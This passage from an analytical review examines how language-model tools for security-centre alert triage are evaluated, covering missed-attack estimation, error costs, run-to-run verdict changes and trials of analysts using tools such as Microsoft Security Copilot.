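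The 99 per cent figure is a share of alarms, not a false-positive rate as the formula defines it. If 99 per cent of alarms are false, precision is 1 per cent. On Axelsson's hypothetical network, a detector with perfect recall would have that precision at a false-positive rate of only 0.2 per cent. CORTEX's false-positive rate of 14.2 per cent therefore does not mean that it cut the share of false alarms from 99 per cent to 14 per cent. If 1 per cent of alerts needed action, about 95 per cent of CORTEX's escalations would still be false alarms.

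### Dismissals that nobody rechecks

A SOC can measure a tool's precision by recording what analysts find when they investigate its escalations. Measuring recall also requires knowing which attacks the tool dismissed, and a closed alert may get no further review. Analysts see false alarms every day but learn of a miss only if something else reveals it. Accordingly, Alahmadi and colleagues' survey participants were much less sure about misses than about false alarms: 5 agreed that their tools often fail to detect events, 6 disagreed and 9 were neutral.

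Yang and colleagues matched 11 successful attacks from 2018 to 2022 with the SOC's network alerts. Four of the attacks triggered no relevant alert, so no triage tool could have caught them. The SOC learned of those four from account owners or other sources.

Changing detection rules can also hide missed attacks. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) points out that triage handles the alerts a rule produces, while narrowing a rule permanently changes the rule. An attack that matches an exclusion raises no alert, so analysts cannot find it by rechecking dismissed alerts.

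#### What 300 clean rechecks show

Suppose a tool dismisses 9,900 of 10,000 alerts, and an analyst rechecks a random sample of 300 dismissals and finds no attacks. If 1 per cent of the dismissals were misses, the chance of finding none in the sample would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. The 95 per cent upper bound on the share of misses is therefore about 1 per cent, or 99 of the 9,900 dismissed alerts. The rule of three, a common shortcut, gives the same bound by dividing 3 by the sample size.

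This result offers little reassurance if attacks are rare. If the 10,000 alerts included only ten attack alerts and the tool dismissed all ten, a sample of 300 would still have a 74 per cent chance of containing none of them. For a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one, the analyst would have to recheck about 2,560 dismissals, more than a quarter of the total.

Reviewers also make mistakes. If they recognised 85 per cent of attacks, the low end of the range that *SIR-Bench* gives for experienced analysts, the same clean sample would be consistent with up to about 116 missed attacks instead of 99.

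Three of the seven attack alerts that AIDA missed were each identical to a harmless line in the logs except for the time and process number. A reviewer who looked only at the alert would probably make the same mistake, so a recheck has to include the surrounding activity.

### Better ways to look for misses

A SOC can recheck more of the dismissals that seem most likely to be wrong, such as those with low stated confidence or an unusual combination of alerts on one machine. Yang and colleagues found such rare combinations in all three attacks that they could analyse this way. The SOC then has to weight the results to account for the uneven sampling. Suppose 900 of the 9,900 dismissals look doubtful, and an analyst rechecks 200 of those and 100 of the other 9,000. If the analyst finds two misses, both in the doubtful group, each counts as 4.5 misses (900 divided by 200), so the estimate is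 nine. Treating all 300 rechecks as one random sample would give an estimate of 66.

The sample of the other 9,000 must also be large enough. If a sample of 100 contains no misses, the upper bound on the share of misses is about 3 per cent, which still allows some 270 among the 9,000.

#### Replayed attacks

A SOC can also plant attacks whose details it knows. Rosso, Campobasso and colleagues (2020), in *SAIBERSOC*, compare this to how LIGO, a gravitational-wave observatory, tests its detection process with artificial signals. Their software joins recorded traces of different attack stages, adapts the addresses to the organisation's network and injects the result into live or recorded traffic. Analysts do not know an attack's timing, type or targets in advance. The software then compares their reports with the known details.

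Rosso and colleagues tested the method on a university's SOC equipment, with 124 students as analysts. It detected the difference in accuracy between a good and a bad configuration, and it showed no differences where none were expected. Professional analysts might perform differently, but the experiment supports using the method to compare configurations.

Replays measure recall only for the kinds of attack in the library, and a SOC needs to replay many attacks to estimate it precisely. If a tool catches 20 out of 20, its true recall could still be as low as 86 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. To show recall of at least 95 per cent with the same confidence, it would have to catch 59 different attacks without a miss. Most tests also assume that attackers have not influenced the logs. Xiao and colleagues, for example, treat log collection, timestamps, parsing and labels as trustworthy.

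#### Running a tool in parallel

Before relying on a tool, a SOC can run it on the live queue without acting on its verdicts or showing them to analysts. This lets the SOC estimate the prevalence of attacks in its own queue and keeps the tool from influencing the analysts' labels. A senior analyst can then investigate the alerts on which the tool and the analysts disagree.

The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many attacks both missed. Suppose analysts find 40 attacks and the tool finds 45, including 36 that the analysts also found. If the two work independently, the tool's recall is about 36/40, or 90 per cent, so its 45 attacks suggest a total of 50. Together they found 49, which leaves one that both missed. The number missed is probably higher, because attacks that are hard for analysts to recognise may well be hard for the tool too.

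### The cost of each kind of error

A missed attack usually costs far more than a needless investigation, so *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) describes triage as cost-sensitive. If a needless investigation costs C and a miss costs M, a SOC should escalate an alert when the probability that it is an attack exceeds C/(C + M). If M is 1,000 times C, the threshold is about 0.1 per cent.

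F1 doesn't account for these consequences, and its ranking of tools can change with how common attacks are. In Tsegai and colleagues' test, AIDA had a much higher F1 than Direct-Prompt (0.958 against 0.744). The table applies both methods' error rates to 10,000 alerts, including ten attack alerts.

| Method | Attack alerts missed, of 10 | False alarms | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | 4.0 | 10 | 0.46 |
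| AIDA | 0.3 | 117 | 0.14 |

Direct-Prompt now has the higher F1, although it misses far more attack alerts. AIDA raises about 29 extra false alarms for each extra attack alert it catches, so it is better if missing an attack alert is worse than about 29 needless investigations. The exact ratio is uncertain because Direct-Prompt raised only one false alarm in the test.

Some benchmarks give recall more weight. The general formula is Fβ = (1 + β²)PR / (β²P + R), where P is precision, R is recall, and a higher β favours recall. *SIR-Bench* uses F3 and reports 0.942 for Amazon's agent. However, the published counts, 14 of 475 attacks missed and 85 of 319 harmless cases escalated, give an F3 of 0.956. The reported figure matches F2. Because 60 per cent of the cases are attacks, an agent that escalated every case would get an F3 of 0.937, only slightly lower than the score for Amazon's agent.

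### Many alerts from one attack

The calculations so far count alerts, but a SOC mainly wants to know how many attacks it will miss. Of the 1,114 alerts that Yang and colleagues linked to successful attacks, 1,101 came from one compromised database server. The other two attacks produced 12 alerts and 1 alert. A tool that caught only the database server's alerts would have 98.8 per cent recall but miss two of the three attacks.

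Counting missed alerts instead of missed attacks can also make a tool look worse than it is. Direct-Prompt has a miss rate of 40.4 per cent, but if its errors were independent and an attack raised five alerts, it would miss all five only about 1 per cent of the time.

But errors on related alerts tend to occur together. AIDA missed all three alerts from the scan for network services, which would happen about once in 33,000 scans if each alert had an independent 3.1 per cent chance of being missed. All five simpler methods missed the same 26 attack alerts, whereas independent errors would have produced about nine such alerts. A test should therefore report how many separate attacks went entirely unnoticed, as Canale did for Gemini 4.

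Random rechecks of dismissals have the same problem. A random sample of 300 of the 9,900 dismissed alerts would almost certainly include one from an attack that produced hundreds of them. If an attack produced only one, the chance that the sample would include it is 3 per cent.

### Different verdicts on repeated runs

A language model may escalate an alert on one run and dismiss it on the next. Tsegai and colleagues ran each method once per alert, so their results do not show how often this happens. *SIR-Bench* reports averages from ten runs over two weeks, with standard deviations of 1 to 3 percentage points. Three points of recall correspond to about 14 of the benchmark's 475 attacks, which is also about how many the agent missed on average.

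Individual verdicts can also change while the average stays the same, because a newly caught attack can offset a newly missed one. On the 300 alerts that Tsegai and colleagues used to compare models, GPT-4.1 and Qwen3.5 9B made the same number of errors of each kind but disagreed on two alerts.

The flip rate, which is the share of cases whose verdict changes between runs, measures this directly. *ALLMTS* (2026), a study of medical triage, reports the flip rate for several language-model methods over ten runs. The least consistent method, which used web search, changed its answer on 13 of 50 cases, or 26 per cent. The rate may be different for security alerts, but a SOC could measure its own by running the same alerts several times.

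A SOC could run a tool three times and escalate an alert if any run flags it. This would catch some attacks that a single run misses, but it would also add false alarms. If AIDA's false alarms were independent from run to run, the queue with ten attack alerts would contain about 348 of them instead of 117. Requiring two of the three runs to agree would remove most of the extra false alarms, but it could also discard an attack that only one run flagged.

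## Trials with analysts and in working security centres

A benchmark scores a tool's verdicts, but in many SOCs an analyst reads the tool's output and then decides. The analyst may correct the tool's mistakes or accept a wrong verdict they would not have reached alone. Trials with analysts can measure how fast and accurate they are with the tool, how much they trust it and how many of its errors they catch. *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (2026) observes that most evaluations assess the system's performance but not how it changes analysts' decisions and accountability.

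A study's design determines how far its results can be credited to the tool. In a randomised trial, researchers choose at random who gets the tool, so the groups otherwise differ only by chance. When a study compares a SOC before and after it adopts a tool, changes in staff, attacks or procedures during the same months may also affect the results.

### Microsoft's randomised trials of Security Copilot

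Security Copilot is Microsoft's language-model assistant for security staff. *Randomized Controlled Trial for Copilot for Security Whitepaper* (Edelman, Bono and colleagues, 2024) describes two randomised trials of the assistant run by Microsoft's own economists. The first had 149 novices with basic IT skills, and the second had 147 security professionals from a staffing agency. In each trial, half used Microsoft Defender with Copilot and half used Defender without it.

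Participants investigated a ransomware attack and a financial fraud run from a hijacked mailbox. They wrote an incident summary and answered multiple-choice questions about the attacker's scripts, the facts of the incident and the right response.

| Average score | Professionals, Copilot | Professionals, control | Novices, Copilot | Novices, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripts, of 5 | 3.97 | 3.54 | 3.84 | 2.87 |
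| Incident facts, of 5 | 3.13 | 3.15 | 3.59 | 2.88 |
| Response, of 5 | 2.97 | 2.95 | 3.87 | 2.70 |
| All questions, of 15 | 9.74 | 9.07 | 9.67 | 7.15 |
| Key facts in the summary, of 15 | 6.95 | 4.67 | 10.61 | 5.89 |

Professionals with Copilot scored 7 per cent higher on the questions overall, almost entirely because they did better on the questions about scripts. The gain may be smaller, because their average scores on the three sections add up to 10.07 with Copilot and 9.64 without, a difference of about 4.5 per cent. Edelman and colleagues do not explain why these sums differ from the overall scores.

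The summaries improved more, but participants could paste in Copilot's own text, so their scores partly measure the software. A language model counted the key facts in each summary, but Edelman and colleagues did not ask it to look for unsupported claims, so a summary could contain false statements without losing marks for content.

Edelman and colleagues estimated how long the control group would have needed to match the accuracy of the participants using Copilot. Compared with that estimate, professionals with Copilot were 23 per cent faster and novices 26 per cent faster. On the response questions, professionals were 26 per cent slower with Copilot, possibly because it often took more than 20 seconds to open and the task was short.

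Users' own estimates of time saved are weak evidence. Novices thought Copilot had saved them 38 minutes on average, but the control group took only 5 minutes longer than they did, partly because many of its members seem to have given up.

Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks were closely linked to what Copilot can do. In live use, Copilot Guided Response offers a triage label on only 41 per cent of incidents. Both scenarios were real attacks, so the trials can't show whether Copilot makes analysts more or less likely to dismiss one. Another Microsoft trial, *Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators* (2024), found a 35 per cent gain in accuracy and a 30 per cent saving in time, but its participants were not SOC analysts.

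### The Cloud Security Alliance study

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, ran a similar comparison with Dropzone AI, which sells an agent that investigates alerts. The study, *Beyond the Hype* (2025), used simulated cases. According to IT Brief New Zealand, it randomly assigned 148 participants to work with or without the agent and scored them against experts' model answers. The same article says Dropzone supported the project as a corporate member but did not influence the findings. Dropzone AI says the control group investigated the same two scenarios as the group using the agent, but did so by hand in Amazon's GuardDuty and Microsoft's Sentinel.

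The Cloud Security Alliance reports that the assisted analysts were faster and more accurate. However, the alerts had already been escalated and needed a person "to validate a malicious finding", according to a passage of the report quoted in Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025). The study therefore tested the work that follows triage, and it provides little evidence about attacks that an analyst might wrongly close at first look.

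Dropzone AI also advertises a 94 per cent figure for analysts' attitudes to AI, but defines it in two ways. It describes the figure in one sentence as the share of analysts who viewed AI more positively after using the agent, and in another as how much more positively they rated it. Neither version measures whether their trust was justified.

### Planted errors in a phishing queue

To test whether analysts catch a tool's mistakes, researchers have to know where the mistakes are. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) studied another Microsoft product, an agent that sorts emails employees have reported as suspicious. The agent had classified all 93 emails in his collection correctly, so he introduced mistakes by reversing its verdict on some of them and attaching a plausible but false explanation.

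Bono randomly divided 167 outside security analysts into three groups. One saw the agent's verdicts and reasons. A control group saw neither and got the emails in random order. The third got the emails in the agent's order, with suspected attacks first, but did not know that an AI had sorted them. Each analyst judged 25 emails, including one attack that the agent had supposedly labelled harmless and one harmless email that it had supposedly labelled malicious.

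| Email | Agent's verdict | Correct, analysts who saw the verdict | Correct, control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Right | 88% | 82% |
| Malicious | Wrong | 54% | 83% |
| Harmless | Right | 86% | 65% |
| Harmless | Wrong | 46% | 52% |

Analysts who saw the agent's verdict missed 46 per cent of the planted attacks, compared with 17 per cent in the control group. This is an example of automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. But the two groups' error rates did not differ significantly when the agent wrongly labelled an email malicious.

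Some reliance was reasonable, since Bono had told the analysts that 95 per cent of the agent's "not malicious" verdicts were right. Those verdicts also helped them recognise harmless emails. The table implies that, with the trial's mix of emails, analysts raised about 14 fewer false alarms for each additional attack they missed. That trade-off is worthwhile under the trial's scoring, which gave four points for a malicious email and one for a harmless one, but not for a SOC that considers a miss 20 times as bad as a false alarm.

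#### Emails that nobody reads

Bono's headline result is that analysts with the agent found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. This assumes that the SOC automatically closes every email the agent calls harmless, as the product does, and that the agent makes no errors. When analysts had to read the whole queue, they took about 51 minutes with the agent's verdicts and 57 without, a difference that was not statistically significant. (The paper labels these times as seconds, but its figures for single emails fit only if the unit is minutes.)

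Bono also calculated results for an agent with 80 per cent precision and recall and a queue in which a fifth of the emails are malicious. The gain in malicious emails found per minute falls to 3.1 times. Combined recall is 70 per cent, because the agent wrongly closes a fifth of the malicious emails and analysts dismiss 12 per cent of the rest. The control group's recall was 79 per cent, but the difference was not significant after adjustment for the analysts' experience.

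He concludes that having analysts check the agent's "not malicious" verdicts is of little use, because analysts tend to agree with the agent. But they caught 54 per cent of the planted attacks, and at that rate checking would raise recall from 70 to about 81 per cent. In a queue of 100 emails, an analyst would have to read 80 more to find about two more attacks, and whether that is worthwhile depends on what those attacks could do.

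SOC staff have similar worries about over-reliance. Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 practitioners at 17 organisations for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*. Most valued language models for routine work such as reports but rejected them for detecting attacks and analysing incidents. As they delegate more to the models, their concern is shifting from false alarms to missed attacks. Over-reliance was on the interviewers' list of risks to discuss, so not all the practitioners raised it unprompted. Interviews also can't measure how often over-reliance leads to missed attacks.

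### Resolution times at Microsoft's customers

In *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity*, Bono, Grana and Xu (2024) used records of 95,522 incidents from live operations, rather than an experiment, to compare 89 organisations that had adopted Microsoft's generative-AI tool with 88 similar ones that had not. In the third month after adoption, the adopters' mean time to resolution was 30 per cent lower than expected without the tool. There was no significant difference in the earlier months.

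The organisations chose whether to adopt the tool. Those that did may have had larger budgets, hired more analysts or already started to reorganise their SOC, and any of these could shorten resolution times. Matching adopters with similar non-adopters removes only the differences that the researchers can measure. Bono and colleagues therefore call their result an association and warn against reading it as proof of cause. Microsoft, however, markets the 30 per cent as a reduction "enabling faster threat containment".

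The study measured the time until someone marked an incident as resolved, whether or not the verdict was right. It did not measure containment. It included only incidents closed within 12 hours, which excluded the longest investigations.

#### A faster average with more missed attacks

Suppose a SOC handles 100 incidents, of which 10 are attacks. Closing a harmless incident takes 20 minutes, and resolving an attack takes 180. The SOC then adopts a tool that saves no time on either kind of work but leads analysts to close some attacks as harmless.

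| Attacks wrongly closed | Total minutes | Mean time to resolution | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 3,600 | 36 minutes | |
| 5 of 10 | 2,800 | 28 minutes | −22% |
| 10 of 10 | 2,000 | 20 minutes | −44% |

The average time is lowest when the SOC misses every attack. Separate averages for harmless incidents and confirmed attacks would stay at 20 and 180 minutes, showing that the saving was false. They would not reveal the missed attacks, though. The SOC would see five confirmed attacks instead of ten and might conclude that the month had been quiet.

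Microsoft's researchers later looked at reopened incidents. Reopening can indicate a wrong closure, but a low reopening rate can also mean that a SOC never discovers the attacks it missed. *Generative AI in Live Operations* (Bono, Grana and colleagues, 2025) reports that adopters' incidents were 68 per cent less likely to be reopened in the main analysis. Without data filtering, the reduction was only 19 per cent and not statistically significant.

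### What analysts ask a language model

In *LLMs in the SOC*, Singh, Tariq and colleagues (2025) studied 3,090 queries that 45 analysts sent to a language model over ten months. The analysts worked for the security firm eSentire in Ireland and Canada, according to SC Magazine UK's *LLM Research Determines Usability in SOCs*. They mainly asked for help understanding technical material and kept important decisions for themselves. In *Collaborative Intelligence*, Lochner and Keplinger (2025) also analysed ten months of GPT-4 use at a large security company and found that about 40 per cent of it concerned complex text strings such as commands.

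Benchmarks of triage verdicts therefore test a task for which these analysts rarely used the model. The analysts averaged only about seven queries each per month. The query logs show what they asked for, but not whether a wrong explanation ever led an analyst to close an alert about a real attack.

### An assistant built inside a university SOC

Two doctoral researchers took jobs as tier-1 analysts in a university SOC to see where a language model could help. *Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps* (Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou), a paper for a 2026 workshop at the NDSS security conference, describes their first results. Much of the work was copying an address from one tool into the next. They built an agent that reads an alert ticket, looks up the outside address in threat intelligence, searches the logs for the internal machine, identifies its owner and drafts a report with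 a verdict.

The researchers tested the agent themselves by handling eight real tickets, each once with it and once without. They alternated the order because the second attempt benefits from the first.

| Order | Tickets | Minutes by hand | Minutes with the agent | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand first | 4 | 63.6 | 27.8 | 56% |
| Agent first | 4 | 41.6 | 39.9 | 4% |
| Both | 8 | 105.1 | 67.7 | 36% |

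The paper gives the saving as approximately 40 per cent, though the total times give 36 per cent. Comparing only first attempts gives 37 per cent, but there were only four of these tickets on each side, and the analysts were the tool's builders. The paper also describes a case in which the agent judged an alert for a database attack to be malicious. When the analyst told it to examine the traffic, the alert turned out to have come from a request for an image with the word "Reverse" in its file name.

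#### Analysts' changes to 108 drafts

The sequel, *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026), follows six experienced analysts who used the assistant on 108 live tickets between April and July 2026. Three of them handled 100 of the tickets. At first the analysts hardly used the assistant, because they did not want to rely on its text summaries of search results. Use rose after the researchers added screenshots of the original pages, which analysts could check at a glance and attach to their reports.

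Analysts reused at least part of the assistant's text on 91 per cent of tickets but kept its verdict on only 67 per cent. The table compares the two verdicts, with some of the counts calculated from the published totals.

| Assistant's verdict | Closed as benign | Closed as uncertain | Closed as malicious | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 38 | 0 | 0 | 38 |
| Uncertain | 26 | 12 | 2 | 40 |
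| Malicious | 7 | 1 | 22 | 30 |

Analysts changed 36 verdicts, 34 of them towards benign. Local knowledge explains many of these changes. Of the 26 uncertain tickets they closed as benign, 15 concerned a tunnelling service that students often run on their own devices. Banstola and colleagues judge that the assistant was clearly wrong in one of the seven outright disagreements and that the other six could have gone either way.

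They also report that analysts remained vigilant, and one analyst caught an invented web address by asking where it had come from. But the analysts accepted all 38 of the assistant's benign verdicts, and Bono's participants relied too much on verdicts of this kind. All 38 may have been correct, or the assistant may have labelled an attack benign without the analysts noticing.

The evidence on speed is also uncertain. The two heaviest users closed tickets in a median of 9.9 and 7.6 minutes, and they estimated that tickets took them 10 to 20 and about 15 minutes by hand. The third took 20.6 minutes, which was within their estimated range for complex tickets but well above their estimate of 8 minutes for routine ones. Analysts chose which tickets to give the assistant, so they may have picked those that suited it.

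Independent field evidence on missed attacks is still lacking. Nobody outside the team reworked the university's tickets, and Microsoft's live studies relied on resolution times and reopened incidents, without rechecking closed incidents or planting test attacks.
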